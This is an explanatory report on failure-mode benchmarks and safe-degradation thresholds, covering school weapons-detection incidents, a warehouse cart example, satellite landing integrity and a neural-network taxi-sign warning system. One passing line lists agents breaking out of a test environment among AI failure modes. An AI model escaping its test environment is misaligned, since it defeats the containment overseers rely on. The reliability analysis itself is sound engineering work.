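# Failure-mode benchmarks and safe-degradation thresholds for AI systems

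## What a degradation specification contains

Every AI system works worse in some conditions than in others. A camera loses detail in fog, and a hospital's prediction model may be used on patients unlike those in its training records. Engineers prepare for this partly with failure-mode benchmarks, which deliberately cause a particular failure and measure how often and how badly the system fails. They also set degradation thresholds, measured values at which the system must warn someone, restrict itself, hand over control or stop. The aim is graceful degradation, in which performance drops in limited steps that the builders foresaw, instead of the system failing suddenly or without anyone noticing. A degradation specification records these decisions before the system is used.

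The 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, shows what can be missing when nobody has agreed on what a degradation specification should contain. On 22 January, a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria, killing another student and then himself. The school district had spent about $1 million on software from Omnilert, which runs an AI model on footage from ordinary security cameras and raises an alert when a gun comes into view. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) confirmed that the system was active that day, but it raised no alert on the shooter. Musa's *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school* reports that district officials said the shooter was too far from the cameras, while Omnilert's chief executive said the gun was not visible.

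Omnilert later told WPLN News, in *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, that its software "did not malfunction in any way". The district had connected about a quarter of the school's cameras to the software, and the only connected camera in the cafeteria pointed at another part of the room. That camera did raise an alert when police later drew their guns in the cafeteria. A wounded student has sued, and his lawyer calls the lack of an earlier alert a failure.

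Omnilert should have specified beforehand how much of a building the cameras must cover and who should be told when coverage falls short. The chief executive gave Musa two figures: detection in less than a second once a gun is visible, and in most cases an emergency response in under 20 seconds. Both assume that the gun is in plain view of a connected camera. The two sides seem to disagree less about what happened than about what the product had to do. It succeeded if its job was to report guns visible to connected cameras, but failed if its job was to warn of an armed student in the cafeteria.

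### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, though they don't all use the terms the same way. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) takes its definitions from the computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or supposed cause of the error. On the wider reading of Omnilert's job, the fault at Antioch was the choice of cameras, the error was the system's "no weapon" state while a gun was in the room, and the failure was the missing alert.

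*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) adopts the international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, which nearly swaps Laprie's meanings of "fault" and "error". In the standard, an error may be a human mistake, and a fault is its manifestation in the software. This report uses Laprie's order from here on. But the standard's definition of failure is useful because it refers to the inability to perform "within specified limits", and without such limits people can argue indefinitely about whether a system has failed.

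A system can fail by stopping, or by carrying on with a wrong output that looks normal. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) counts both as failures of an AI service, with examples such as an unreachable server and semantically incorrect text. Wrong output is usually harder to notice than a stopped system, and it is typical of learned models because of how they compute. A conventional program often halts with an error message when its input breaks a rule, but a trained image classifier has no such rule. It turns any picture of the right size into a score, so a picture full of dust gets a score in the same format as a clear one, and that score can be high.

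A system can also fail without any part breaking. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, a technician accepts it, and the repair goes wrong although no single component appears to have failed.

### Listing the ways to fail

The usual way to find such cases in advance is failure mode and effects analysis. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) cites a US Department of Defense procedure for it that dates from 1980. A team goes through the system function by function and lists the ways each could go wrong, which are called failure modes. For each one, the team works out the effect, grades its severity and writes down how someone would notice the failure.

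An imaginary driverless cart carries pallets through a warehouse at 2 metres per second and brakes when its camera model detects a person ahead. Three rows from an analysis of the cart might look like this.

| Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Means of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera sends no picture | The cart brakes and blocks the aisle | Low | A timer that trips after 0.2 seconds without a picture |
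| The model misses a person in dusty air | The cart drives on and may hit the person | High | None in the model's output; needs a separate check |
| The model reports a person where plastic wrap is hanging | The cart brakes for nothing, and staff may start to override it | Low, rising with frequency | A worker's review of each stop |

The row without a built-in signal is the dangerous one. Pan and colleagues adapt the method to AI with twelve failure modes, from drifting data to agents that break out of a test environment, and give typical causes, detection signals and controls for each. One of their signals for drifting data is error on sentinel cases, which are inputs whose right answer the operator already knows. The cart can use the same idea if the warehouse puts a life-size cardboard figure beside the route every 12 metres and stores the positions in the cart's map. Whenever the cart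 comes within 4 metres of a figure, the model should report a person, and the software can count the times it doesn't.

An analysis of this kind covers only the failures that the team writing it thought of. If the team had never considered that a camera might point the wrong way, the analysis would have had no row for what happened at Antioch.

### The six parts

A row in the table identifies a danger but doesn't specify what the cart should do about it. A complete specification has six parts, including a number, a deadline and an action that the row lacks.

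| Part | Entry for the cart |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | The model misses a standing person 4 metres ahead in dusty air |
| Quantity measured | Misses among the last 100 cardboard figures |
| Limit | 3 misses |
| Time allowed | 10 minutes from the start of the decline; 1 second from the third miss |
| Required response | Slow to 1 metre per second, stay out of the forklift aisle and alert the supervisor; stop if the model misses a figure at 2 metres |
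| Condition for returning to normal | At most 1 miss in 100 new figures, then release by the supervisor |

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey on robots and other AI systems with bodies, lists nearly the same entries for every condition an operator monitors. It also includes who has authority to resolve the event, which for the cart is the supervisor.

The one-second limit starts at the third miss, so it doesn't include the time it takes for three misses to occur. At full speed the cart passes a cardboard figure every 6 seconds. If a burst bag of cement suddenly raises the miss rate to 30 per cent, the third miss comes after ten figures on average, so the cart drives at full speed for about a minute through dusty air in which its model is unreliable. A warehouse that finds a minute too long must put the figures closer together or add a faster, cruder signal, such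 as image contrast. The miss count is also weak evidence of how well the model detects a crouching worker in dark overalls, because the figures stand still and their clothing never changes.

The return condition is easy to forget, and a false alert from Omnilert's software shows the consequences. On 20 October 2025, the software wrongly flagged a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, as having a gun. He had been holding a bag of crisps, but the state's inspector general for education found that his hand movement had triggered the alert, The Banner reported. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert came at 7:04 p.m., and reviewers had cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct, and the first patrol arrived at 7:23.

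A lawsuit over the incident alleges that eight officers came, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed the student and three friends. According to Simpson's (2026) account of the suit in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, the officers had not seen the cancellation. People were still responding to the alert after the software had returned to normal. The district says administrators receive cancellations as well as alerts, but its timeline has no step at which anyone confirms having read a cancellation.

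### What the system does after the limit

The cart slows down when it encounters dust and stops when its camera fails. Both are legitimate designs. Slowing down is an example of graceful degradation, in which a system continues with reduced function. Stopping is an example of fail-safe design, in which a system gives up its function and goes to a harmless state. A fail-operational system keeps full function, as the cart would if an equally good second camera took over.

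Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found car engineers using these labels in conflicting senses, or without any definition, and proposed a formal version. For a combination of faults $f$, they define the system's operability $o(f)$. It is 1 if the system stays safe and keeps performing its function, 0 if it stays safe but no longer performs it, and −1 otherwise. They then compare the available performance $p_a(f)$ with the nominal performance $p_{nom}$ expected of a fault-free system:

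- fail-safe: $o(f) = 0$
- fail-operational: $o(f) = 1$ and $p_a(f) \geq p_{nom}$
- fail-degraded, their term for graceful degradation: $o(f) = 1$ and $p_a(f) < p_{nom}$
- fail-unsafe: $o(f) = -1$

Their example of fail-degraded behaviour is the limp-home mode of a combustion engine, which lets a driver finish the trip at reduced speed.

A label holds only for the stated faults, written $f$ in these formulas, and a single combination that the designers did not cover is enough to invalidate it for the whole system. Ten possible faults make 1,024 combinations, including the one with no faults. The label also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Stolte and colleagues describe electronic steering with two motors, one of which switches itself off after a fault. That motor is fail-safe, but the steering as a whole is fail-operational if the other motor can supply the full required torque,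 and fail-degraded if it can supply only part of it but still enough to drive safely.

Their definitions assume a sufficient specification and a complete account of the technology's limitations, which is a large assumption for a learned model. The cart's camera can miss a person in dust even when it has no fault, so the labels apply to it only if the dust counts as a fault.

A degraded mode needs capability limits of its own, because "the same but slower" may not be safe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* makes this a requirement, and the cart shows why. Its stopping distance is

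$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t$ the reaction time and $a$ the braking deceleration. With half a second to react and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the cart needs 3 metres to stop from full speed, which fits within its normal detection distance of 4 metres. Suppose dust cuts that distance to 2 metres. At 1 metre per second the cart stops within 1 metre. At 1.6 metres per second, which is also "reduced speed", it needs 2.08 metres and hits whoever is standing there.

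Slowing down can also make another danger worse. A cart crosses a 4-metre-wide forklift aisle in 2 seconds at full speed and 4 seconds at half speed, so the specification has to keep a slowed cart out of the aisle. Even stopping can be dangerous, for instance when a robot is supporting a person.

### Where the numbers hold

These calculations assume a dry floor. A system's operating domain is the set of conditions it is designed and approved for, which for the cart would include the floor, the lighting and the kinds of load. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues that labels such as "indoor operation" are too broad because they leave out variables that directly affect capability and risk. Pan and colleagues go further, treating a reliability claim as valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a stated set of operating conditions and documented evidence.

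Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build or test a model and the data it now receives. It can occur inside the written operating domain. If the warehouse issues hooded winter jackets that are not in the training pictures, the model may miss more people even though the floor is still dry and the lights still work. Wording the domain carefully helps only with changes that someone thought to name, which is a reason to measure performance during use as well.

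### Misses against false alarms

A monitor can make two kinds of error. A missed detection occurs when performance has fallen below the limit and the monitor gives no warning, and a false alarm occurs when it warns of a decline that has not happened. Suppose the cart's model misses 1 figure in 100 under normal conditions and 5 in 100 when the dust is unacceptable, and that the misses are independent. The binomial distribution then gives the chance of each kind of error in one window of 100 figures.

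| Misses needed for a warning | False alarm, clean air | Missed detection, dusty air |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 4% |
| 3 | 8% | 12% |
| 4 | 2% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 44% |

Changing the threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other, and no row in the table keeps both low. The specification's limit of 3 is a compromise that someone has to justify by weighing the risk of injuring a worker against the work lost to false alarms. A larger window of 200 figures, with a threshold of 6 misses, keeps false alarms near 2 per cent and cuts missed detections to about 6 per cent, but the cart needs 20 minutes to fill it, twice the time the specification allows.

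Weapons detectors also face a trade-off between missed weapons and false alarms. In a complaint against the scanner maker Evolv, the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that one of its AI scanners had missed a seven-inch knife, which was then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50 per cent.

A single accuracy target hides this choice. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that Hempfield Area High School switched off a detector that looks for concealed weapons with Wi-Fi signals after it kept flagging binders and water bottles. The superintendent said it fell far short of the 95 per cent accuracy the school had hoped for. If 95 per cent meant judging 95 of every 100 people correctly, a detector that met the target would still have raised 50 false alarms each morning among 1,000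 unarmed students, while one that never raised an alarm would have scored 100 per cent on the same students.

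## Satellite guidance for landing aircraft: a limit on errors nobody notices

Civil aviation sets separate limits for missed errors and false alarms. Its satellite guidance for landing contains no learned model, but the US version has used a numerical degradation threshold since 2003. That provides a long record of how such a threshold works in practice.

On one kind of approach, a pilot descends through cloud on instruments to 200 feet (61 metres) above the ground, and must climb away if the runway is not visible by then. Suppose the height calculated from satellite signals is 50 metres too high. The pilot follows the displayed path and flies 50 metres too low, while every display that relies on the satellite signals looks normal.

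Good average accuracy gives little protection because the dangerous errors are rare. The textbook chapter *Satellite Based Augmentation Systems (SBAS)* reports that corrected GPS in the US has a vertical error below 1.2 metres 95 per cent of the time. It also lists five GPS faults from 2008 onwards. In one, a satellite broadcast orbit data that was wrong by more than 400 metres. In two others, a satellite's clock drifted for roughly an hour, adding about a metre of error per minute, which is hard to notice at first.

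GPS alone doesn't reliably warn of such faults, so an augmentation system adds the warning. The US system, WAAS, has 38 reference stations at precisely surveyed positions. Master stations use the reference stations' measurements to calculate corrections and an error bound for each. Geostationary satellites broadcast both to aircraft, along with alerts to stop using a faulty satellite. Europe's equivalent is EGNOS.

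### The requirements

Aviation regulators judge a navigation system by four criteria. Accuracy is how close the indicated position usually is to the true one. Integrity is the assurance that the error stays within a known bound or that the user gets a warning in time. Continuity is the probability that a service working at the start of an operation will keep working until the end, and availability is the share of time that pilots can use the service.

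Integrity needs four more terms:

- The alert limit is the largest position error that an operation can tolerate.
- The protection level is the receiver's own upper bound on its current error, which the true error should exceed only with a very small, stated probability.
- The time to alert is the longest permitted delay between the error going out of tolerance and the warning.
- The integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit and no timely warning comes.

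*Advanced RAIM*, a textbook chapter on how receivers check satellite signals against each other, gives the requirements for LPV-200, the approach down to 200 feet.

| Requirement | LPV-200 |
|---|---|
| Vertical alert limit | 35 m |
| Horizontal alert limit | 40 m |
| Time to alert | 6 seconds |
| Integrity risk | 2 in 10 million per approach |
| Risk of losing the service | 8 in a million per 15 seconds |
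| Vertical accuracy | 4 m, 95% of the time |

The time to alert depends on how close the aircraft is to the ground. The Civil Aviation Authority of the Philippines' *Memorandum Circular No. 05-2020* (2020) reproduces the international table, which allows 5 minutes in cruising flight but only 6 seconds on a precision approach. An airliner flying at 70 metres per second on a 3-degree descent loses about 22 metres of height in 6 seconds. A car at motorway speed travels about 180 metres in that time, so the same 6-second limit can be far too long for a driver.

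Based on the two risks in the table, the standard allows 400 interruptions for every hazardous error without a warning. This uses the usual assumption that an approach lasts 150 seconds, in which case the system may interrupt about 8 approaches in 100,000. Interruptions are less dangerous because the pilot can normally climb away and try again.

### How the receiver computes its protection level

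A receiver can't measure its own position error, since it would have to know the true position. It works out how large the error could plausibly be, starting with the variance of the distance error for each satellite $i$:

$$\sigma_i^2 = \sigma_{sat,i}^2 + \sigma_{iono,i}^2 + \sigma_{tropo,i}^2 + \sigma_{air,i}^2$$

The four terms cover the satellite's remaining orbit and clock errors, the signal's delay in the ionosphere (the electrically charged upper atmosphere), its delay in the lower atmosphere, and noise and reflections at the aircraft. The ground system broadcasts bounds for the first two, and the receiver calculates the other two from fixed formulas.

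Next comes the satellite geometry. The matrix $G$ has one row per satellite, containing the direction to it and an entry for the receiver's clock. The matrix $W$ has the values $1/\sigma_i^2$ on its diagonal, so that less certain satellites count for less. The receiver then calculates

$$P = (G^T W G)^{-1}, \qquad \sigma_v = \sqrt{p_{33}}$$

where $p_{33}$ is the entry of $P$ for the vertical direction and $\sigma_v$ is the standard deviation of the height error.

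A simplified case shows why geometry matters. Suppose the receiver already knows its horizontal position and needs only its height and its clock error, and that every satellite has the same $\sigma$. The matrix formula then reduces to

$$\sigma_v = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\sin\theta_i - \overline{\sin\theta})^2}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the satellite's angle above the horizon and the bar marks the average. A height error changes the measured distance to a satellite overhead almost one for one but hardly affects the distance to a satellite near the horizon, whereas a clock error changes every distance equally. The receiver can therefore separate the two errors only if the satellites are at different angles.

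With $\sigma$ = 2 metres and satellites at 11, 24, 37 and 60 degrees, $\sigma_v$ is about 4 metres. If the ground system withdraws the satellite at 60 degrees, $\sigma_v$ rises to about 7 metres, although the other three signals are as good as before.

The last step is a multiplication:

$$VPL = 5.33\,\sigma_v$$

where $VPL$ is the vertical protection level. *Satellite Based Augmentation Systems* explains the multiplier. The designers allowed a risk of 1 in 10 million per approach, half the international figure, and assigned 98 per cent of it to vertical errors. In a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, a share of 9.8 in 100 million lies more than 5.33 standard deviations from the mean.

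With all four satellites, the protection level is 21 metres, below the alert limit of 35 metres, so the approach to 200 feet continues. With three, it is 37 metres, and the pilot must abandon that approach. A related approach that ends at 250 feet has a vertical alert limit of 50 metres, so a pilot who learns of the problem before starting down can use it as a degraded mode.

### Four outcomes

The receiver compares only the protection level with the alert limit, but the outcome also depends on the true error. The European Space Agency (ESA) distinguishes these outcomes, shown here with figures for LPV-200.

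| Protection level | True vertical error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 21 m | 2 m | Normal operation |
| 37 m | 2 m | Service unavailable, although the position is good |
| 21 m | 25 m | Misleading information: the bound is wrong, but the error is below 35 m |
| 21 m | 40 m | Hazardously misleading information |

Misleading information counts as a failure even when the flight is in no danger, because the protection level was wrong and might be further off next time. The US National Academies have published a stricter definition, under which any error larger than the protection level is hazardous.

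Operators can check for these outcomes at stations whose true position they know. They divide the position error by the protection level, and a ratio above 1 means the information was misleading. The *EGNOS Annual Performance Report 2025* (2026), published by ESSP, the company that runs the European service, records no such event for LPV-200 during the year. For a less demanding type of approach, the highest horizontal ratio was 0.89, at Djerba in Tunisia. FLYING magazine reports that WAAS has had no recorded case of hazardously misleading information since its public release.

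These are good records, but they can't establish a risk of 2 in 10 million by themselves. Neighbouring stations receive signals from the same satellites through much the same atmosphere, so their measurements aren't independent trials. The safety case depends heavily on threat models, which describe each event that could cause a large error, how large the error could be and how likely the event is. According to the National Academies' text, the need for these models was the most important lesson from building WAAS, and the one most lacking at the start.

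### What caution costs

At Barrow in northern Alaska, the vertical error was below 2 metres 95 per cent of the time in the last quarter of 2025, according to the FAA's *Wide Area Augmentation System Performance Analysis Report* (2026). But the 99th-percentile protection level was almost 34 metres, and LPV-200 was available for 98.93 per cent of the quarter, compared with 100 per cent at Atlanta. The service was therefore unavailable at Barrow for about 24 hours, although the position was probably usable for most of that time.

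The main cause is disturbance of the ionosphere during solar storms. When WAAS detects a storm, it degrades gracefully by raising its error bounds enough to rule out the most demanding vertical guidance but still permit horizontal guidance. It is slow to return to normal. The storm detectors stay on for some time after the ionosphere appears calm, and a satellite that fails a signal-quality check stays out of use for twelve hours after its signal recovers. On 12 October 2025, a storm reduced LPV-200 coverage in Canada for more than ten hours.

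Europe lost the service for longer. ESSP suspended LPV-200 north of 60 degrees between November 2024 and February 2025, near the peak of the solar cycle, and restored the full service only on 3 July. The ionosphere is even more difficult over India, which is close to the magnetic equator. Coordinates' *GNSS SBAS constellation specific monthly analysis summary April 2026* (2026) reports vertical protection levels there peaking near 200 metres on a disturbed day. Pilots could not have flown LPV-200 with a bound that wide, but the wide bound also prevents a storm from causing an error nobody notices.

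### Carrying the method over to a camera

The multiplier of 5.33 gives the right risk only if large errors are as rare as the Gaussian curve implies. Engineers can test this by calculating the standard deviation from the bound that contains 95 per cent of errors and again from the bound that contains 99.9 per cent. The two results should agree, but for ionospheric errors the second is larger, so extreme errors are more common than the curve predicts. The designers therefore use an inflated Gaussian, wide enough to cover the extremes.

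This calculation can fail for a learned model that looks accurate. For example, a camera system's height error might be Gaussian with a standard deviation of 4 metres, except that in 1 image in 10,000 the system mistakes a taxiway for the runway and is wrong by 60 metres. Over all images, the standard deviation would be 4.04 metres and the protection level would still be about 22 metres. But the true error would exceed that bound in at least 1 image in 10,000, which is a thousand times the risk the multiplier is supposed to allow. Inflating the bound to cover the 60-metre error would not help, because the bound would then exceed the 35-metre limit.

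Satellite receivers check for faults of this kind by comparing redundant measurements. *Advanced RAIM* illustrates this with two measurements of the same quantity, each with a standard deviation of 1, that read 0 and 10. Their average is 5, but they differ by about seven times what noise would normally produce, so at least one is probably faulty. If both had the same fault, they would agree and the check would pass.

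Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, applied such a check to a neural network that locates points on a runway in a camera image. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, added the protection levels. In their method, the network gives a pixel position and an uncertainty for each runway corner, and a solver finds the aircraft position and orientation that fit the corners best. The protection level in each direction is

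$$PL = g\,\lambda + k\,\sigma$$

The term $k\,\sigma$ covers ordinary noise, as in the satellite formula, and $g\,\lambda$ covers a fault that the check misses. $\lambda$ is the amount of disagreement between the corners that a fault can cause and still have a small, specified chance of passing the check, and $g$ is the position error per unit of disagreement for the worst possible fault.

The researchers tested the formula on a simulated runway 3 kilometres long. With the camera 1 kilometre from the runway threshold and only the four corners in use, the protection level along the direction of flight was over 400 metres. Four corners give eight pixel coordinates for six unknowns, which leaves little redundancy to expose a fault. With 30 points along the runway edges, the protection level fell below 26 metres. At 2 kilometres, supplying the aircraft's orientation from another instrument cut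 the protection level along the direction of flight from over 700 metres to under 140, and brought the vertical protection level to about 6 metres.

The calculation works, and with enough points it gives bounds of a useful size. But the simulation used artificial Gaussian noise in place of a neural network's errors, and its integrity risk of 1 in 100,000 is 50 times the LPV-200 figure. Bruvik and colleagues also had to assume how often the network mislocates a point. They chose 1 in 10,000, with each point failing independently, and state that such networks, unlike satellites, have no calibrated fault model.

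The assumption that corner faults are independent is the more doubtful one. A misidentified runway edge, one of the paper's examples of a fault, would normally displace two corners together, but with only four corners the method can check for only one faulty corner at a time. At the paper's assumed rate, about 4 images in 10,000 contain a fault. If a tenth of those faults affected two corners, the unchecked risk would be 4 in 100,000, four times the total allowance, and no finite protection level would meet the requirement. More points would let the method check for double faults, but fog or glare could displace many points at once.

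*From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) offers some encouraging evidence about ordinary errors. It found that a Gaussian model suits runway points comparatively well, partly because runways vary little in shape and are seldom hidden from view. However, this kind of calibration mostly tests common errors, and the protection level depends on rare ones. Bruvik and colleagues say that operational use would require a proven limit on the network's fault rate, and they plan to test the method on real runway images. Supporting even their assumed rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30,000 independent predictions without a fault, and successive frames from the same approach are not independent.

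## A camera that warns taxiing aircraft: turning a safety target into an error rate

Bruvik and colleagues assumed a fault rate for their network and calculated its effect on the aircraft. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works in the other direction, from the failure rate allowed for an aircraft system to the error rate allowed for its network. The system in this case warns pilots when they taxi towards a no-entry sign.

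A camera on the aircraft films the view ahead. A neural network checks each image for the sign, and a short conventional program uses twelve consecutive images to decide whether to confirm the sign. If it does, a controller sends an alert to the cockpit. The design, from a 2024 safety assessment by Dmitriev and colleagues, can also brake the aircraft automatically, but Pai derives requirements for the alert alone.

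### From the aircraft to the network

Civil aviation guidance grades a failure by its worst credible effect and sets a maximum average probability for each grade. A "minor" failure slightly reduces safety margins or slightly adds to the crew's workload, and its limit is one in 1,000 per flight hour. For large airliners, the limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion per flight hour. The missing alert counts as minor because the pilots are already watching for signs, and the system only backs them up in case they are distracted.

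Engineers divide this allowance among the parts of the system with a fault tree. The top of the tree is the failure they want to avoid, here a malfunction of the alert, and the branches below it are the events that could cause it. For example, the cockpit warning system might malfunction, a piece of hardware might fail at random, or the image-recognition component might not confirm a sign that is there. Any one of these is enough to cause the failure, so the probability of failure is roughly the sum of their probabilities, and that sum has to stay within the allowance.

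An average flight lasts four hours, so 0.001 per hour is 0.004 per flight. The tree allocates a tenth of that, 0.0004, to the image-recognition component. An average flight passes two no-entry signs, so the component may miss each sign with a probability of at most 0.0002, or one in 5,000. Pai states this limit per taxi operation.

He also corrects the 2024 tree, which treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function. An alert can be missing while every part of the system is switched on and available, so the two events need separate branches.

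Putting a neural network into the tree at all is a departure from normal practice. Aviation engineers calculate failure probabilities for hardware, which wears out and breaks at random. For software they calculate none, and instead follow stricter development procedures the more dangerous the function is. A trained network is software too, and the same image always produces the same answer. Pai's reply is that the images themselves arrive with certain frequencies, so the wrong answers do as well:

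$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_x \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

Here $\Pr(x)$ is how often image $x$ occurs in use, and $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 if the network $f$ gets that image wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Suppose a network misses the sign in every image with heavy rain and in no others. If 3 per cent of the images have heavy rain, its failure probability is 3 per cent. At an airport where 6 per cent of the images have heavy rain, the same network has a failure probability of 6 per cent.

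### Six detections out of twelve

The program has little time to collect its twelve images. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, about 15.4 metres per second, a pilot who takes 3 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 66 metres to stop. The design requires detection at distances up to 85 metres. That leaves 19 metres, which the aircraft covers in 1.2 seconds, so the camera has to deliver about ten usable images a second.

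The program confirms the sign if the network has detected it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on 7 or more. If $p$ is the chance of a miss in one image, and the misses are independent of each other, the binomial distribution gives

$$P(\text{sign missed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{12-i}$$

where $\binom{12}{i}$ counts the ways in which $i$ misses can fall among twelve images. With $p = 0.1$ the result is 0.00005, or one sign in 20,000, which is a quarter of what the fault tree allows. With $p = 0.124$ it is 0.0002015, a hair over the target. Pai reads 0.124 off a graph as the limit and sets the requirement at 0.1, which leaves some margin.

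A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten is not very good by current standards, but a vote among twelve images reduces the miss rate to one sign in 20,000, at least on paper. The result depends on the choice of distribution. Dmitriev and colleagues had used the Poisson distribution instead of the binomial, and arrived at a permitted miss rate of 0.19 per image with 5 detections required. With those values, the binomial formula gives a 0.0004 probability of missing the sign, twice the target.

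The number of detections required also sets the balance between missed signs and false alerts. The table assumes that the network misses a sign in 10 per cent of the images that contain one, as in Pai's requirement, and reports a sign in 10 per cent of the images that contain none. The second figure is invented for illustration.

| Detections required | Chance of missing a real sign | Chance of a false alert per 12 images |
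|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0000002 | 0.026 |
| 5 | 0.000003 | 0.004 |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 |
| 7 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |

Requiring 7 detections exceeds the 0.0002 limit. Requiring 6 stays within it, but the chance of a false alert is 0.0005 for each set of twelve images. A taxiing aircraft goes through a new set every 1.2 seconds, so the system would raise a false alert about every 37 minutes of taxiing. Pai considers only occasions when a sign is present, and he says that leaving out false detections makes his requirements too optimistic.

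One of his ten requirements is hard to interpret. It caps the share of misses in a set of twelve images at 0.187, which is the average for $p = 0.1$ plus one standard deviation. If the cap applies to each set, it allows at most 2 misses, since 3 out of 12 is 0.25. But a network that misses exactly 10 per cent of images, which is allowed, would have 3 or more misses in about 11 per cent of sets. The cap would make more sense as an early warning for a maintenance team, who could track how often sets exceed it, than as a condition every set must meet.

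### How many images to test

Nobody can know the network's true miss rate, because that would take every image it will ever receive. A test gives an estimate, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far off the estimate is likely to be:

$$\Pr(|R - \hat{R}| > \varepsilon) \leq 2e^{-2\eta\varepsilon^2}$$

$R$ is the true miss rate, $\hat{R}$ the rate in the test, $\varepsilon$ the largest error the engineers will tolerate and $\eta$ the number of independent test images. If they want the chance of a larger error to be at most $\delta$, they need

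$$\eta \geq \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

Pai sets $\delta$ at 0.001. He sets the tolerance at 0.012, half the gap between the limit of 0.124 and the requirement of 0.1, to leave a safety margin. Dividing the natural logarithm of 2,000, about 7.601, by 0.000288 gives 26,393 images after rounding up. If the network misses exactly 10 per cent of them, its true miss rate is very probably no higher than 0.112. At that rate, the binomial formula gives a missed-sign probability of about 0.0001, half the target.

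The safety factor quadruples the number of images needed because it halves the tolerance. Without it, about 6,600 would be enough. Hoeffding's inequality is also pessimistic, since it holds for any distribution of bounded errors. Pai mentions the normal approximation to the binomial as an alternative that needs fewer images where its assumptions hold, roughly 6,800 for the same tolerance.

The harder condition is that the images must be independent and representative of the operating domain. The twelve images from one approach to a sign are no more independent than successive frames from a landing approach, so the test team can't count all twelve and collect the required 26,393 images in only 2,200 approaches. In the worst case, the team needs a separate approach for every image, across enough airports and kinds of weather to match real use.

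### When one cause spoils every image

The vote among twelve images also assumes that misses are independent, and here the assumption distorts the result far more. Twelve pictures taken within 1.2 seconds share the same low sun and dirt on the lens. Suppose glare spoils all twelve images for some signs and the remaining misses are independent. The network misses exactly 10 per cent of images overall in every row of the next table.

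| Signs for which glare spoils all 12 images | Chance of missing a sign | Multiple of the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00005 | 0.25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 50 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 500 |

In the last row, all the misses come from glare, so the vote doesn't help and the component misses signs as often as the network misses images. A test that only counts missed images would give all four networks the same score. If milder glare raises the miss rate to 50 per cent for 1 sign in 100, and the misses are otherwise independent, those signs alone raise the missed-sign probability to about 0.004, roughly 19 times the target.

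Pai accepts that the images are correlated, so the independence condition fails. He argues that the binomial model is used only to write the requirements, and that engineers must then verify the finished system against all ten requirements on realistic sequences, without using the binomial model. He adds that a network with random errors falls between one that is always right and one that is always wrong. He concludes that requirements derived from random errors should be the tolerable worst case, and that a network with a different pattern of errors will also meet the target if it meets those requirements.

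That last argument doesn't work for the per-image requirement alone, because the network in the table's last row meets that requirement exactly and still misses one sign in ten. That network would fail the first requirement on Pai's list, that the whole component miss a sign with a probability below 0.0002. So the derivation holds despite the objection, but only if someone tests complete approaches to signs as well as images. The 0.1 figure can't replace that larger test, but it is useful to the people training the network, because a network that doesn't meet it isn't worth testing further.

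Pai also assumes a working camera, an uncorrupted video signal and no similar-looking objects near the sign. The miss rate stays constant only if the distribution of images in service does not change, so he relies on a careful description of the operating domain and on something upstream that keeps unsuitable images away from the network. He leaves damaged or abnormal images to future work and proposes to count the failures they cause within the same 0.124, which would leave less room for ordinary mistakes.

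The ten requirements don't set a degradation threshold for use in service, a point at which the system must warn the crew that the camera's view has become too poor. A crew that hears no alert can't tell whether there is no sign or the camera has missed one. The missing threshold may be tolerable for a minor failure, with pilots looking out of the window, but it would be harder to defend if crews came to rely on the alert.

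### Fifteen thousand signs without a miss

Testing complete approaches runs into a difficulty that affects every rare failure. If a component misses each sign with probability $q$, it gets through $n$ independent signs without a miss with probability $(1-q)^n$. To rule out a given $q$ with 95 per cent confidence, the test team needs this value to be at most 0.05, which works out at

$$n \approx \frac{3}{q}$$

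Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a limit of 0.0002, it requires 15,000 signs without a miss, or 7,500 average flights. A component with a true miss rate of 0.00005, a quarter of the limit, has only a 47 per cent chance of passing this test. If the team allows for one miss, it needs nearly 24,000 signs.

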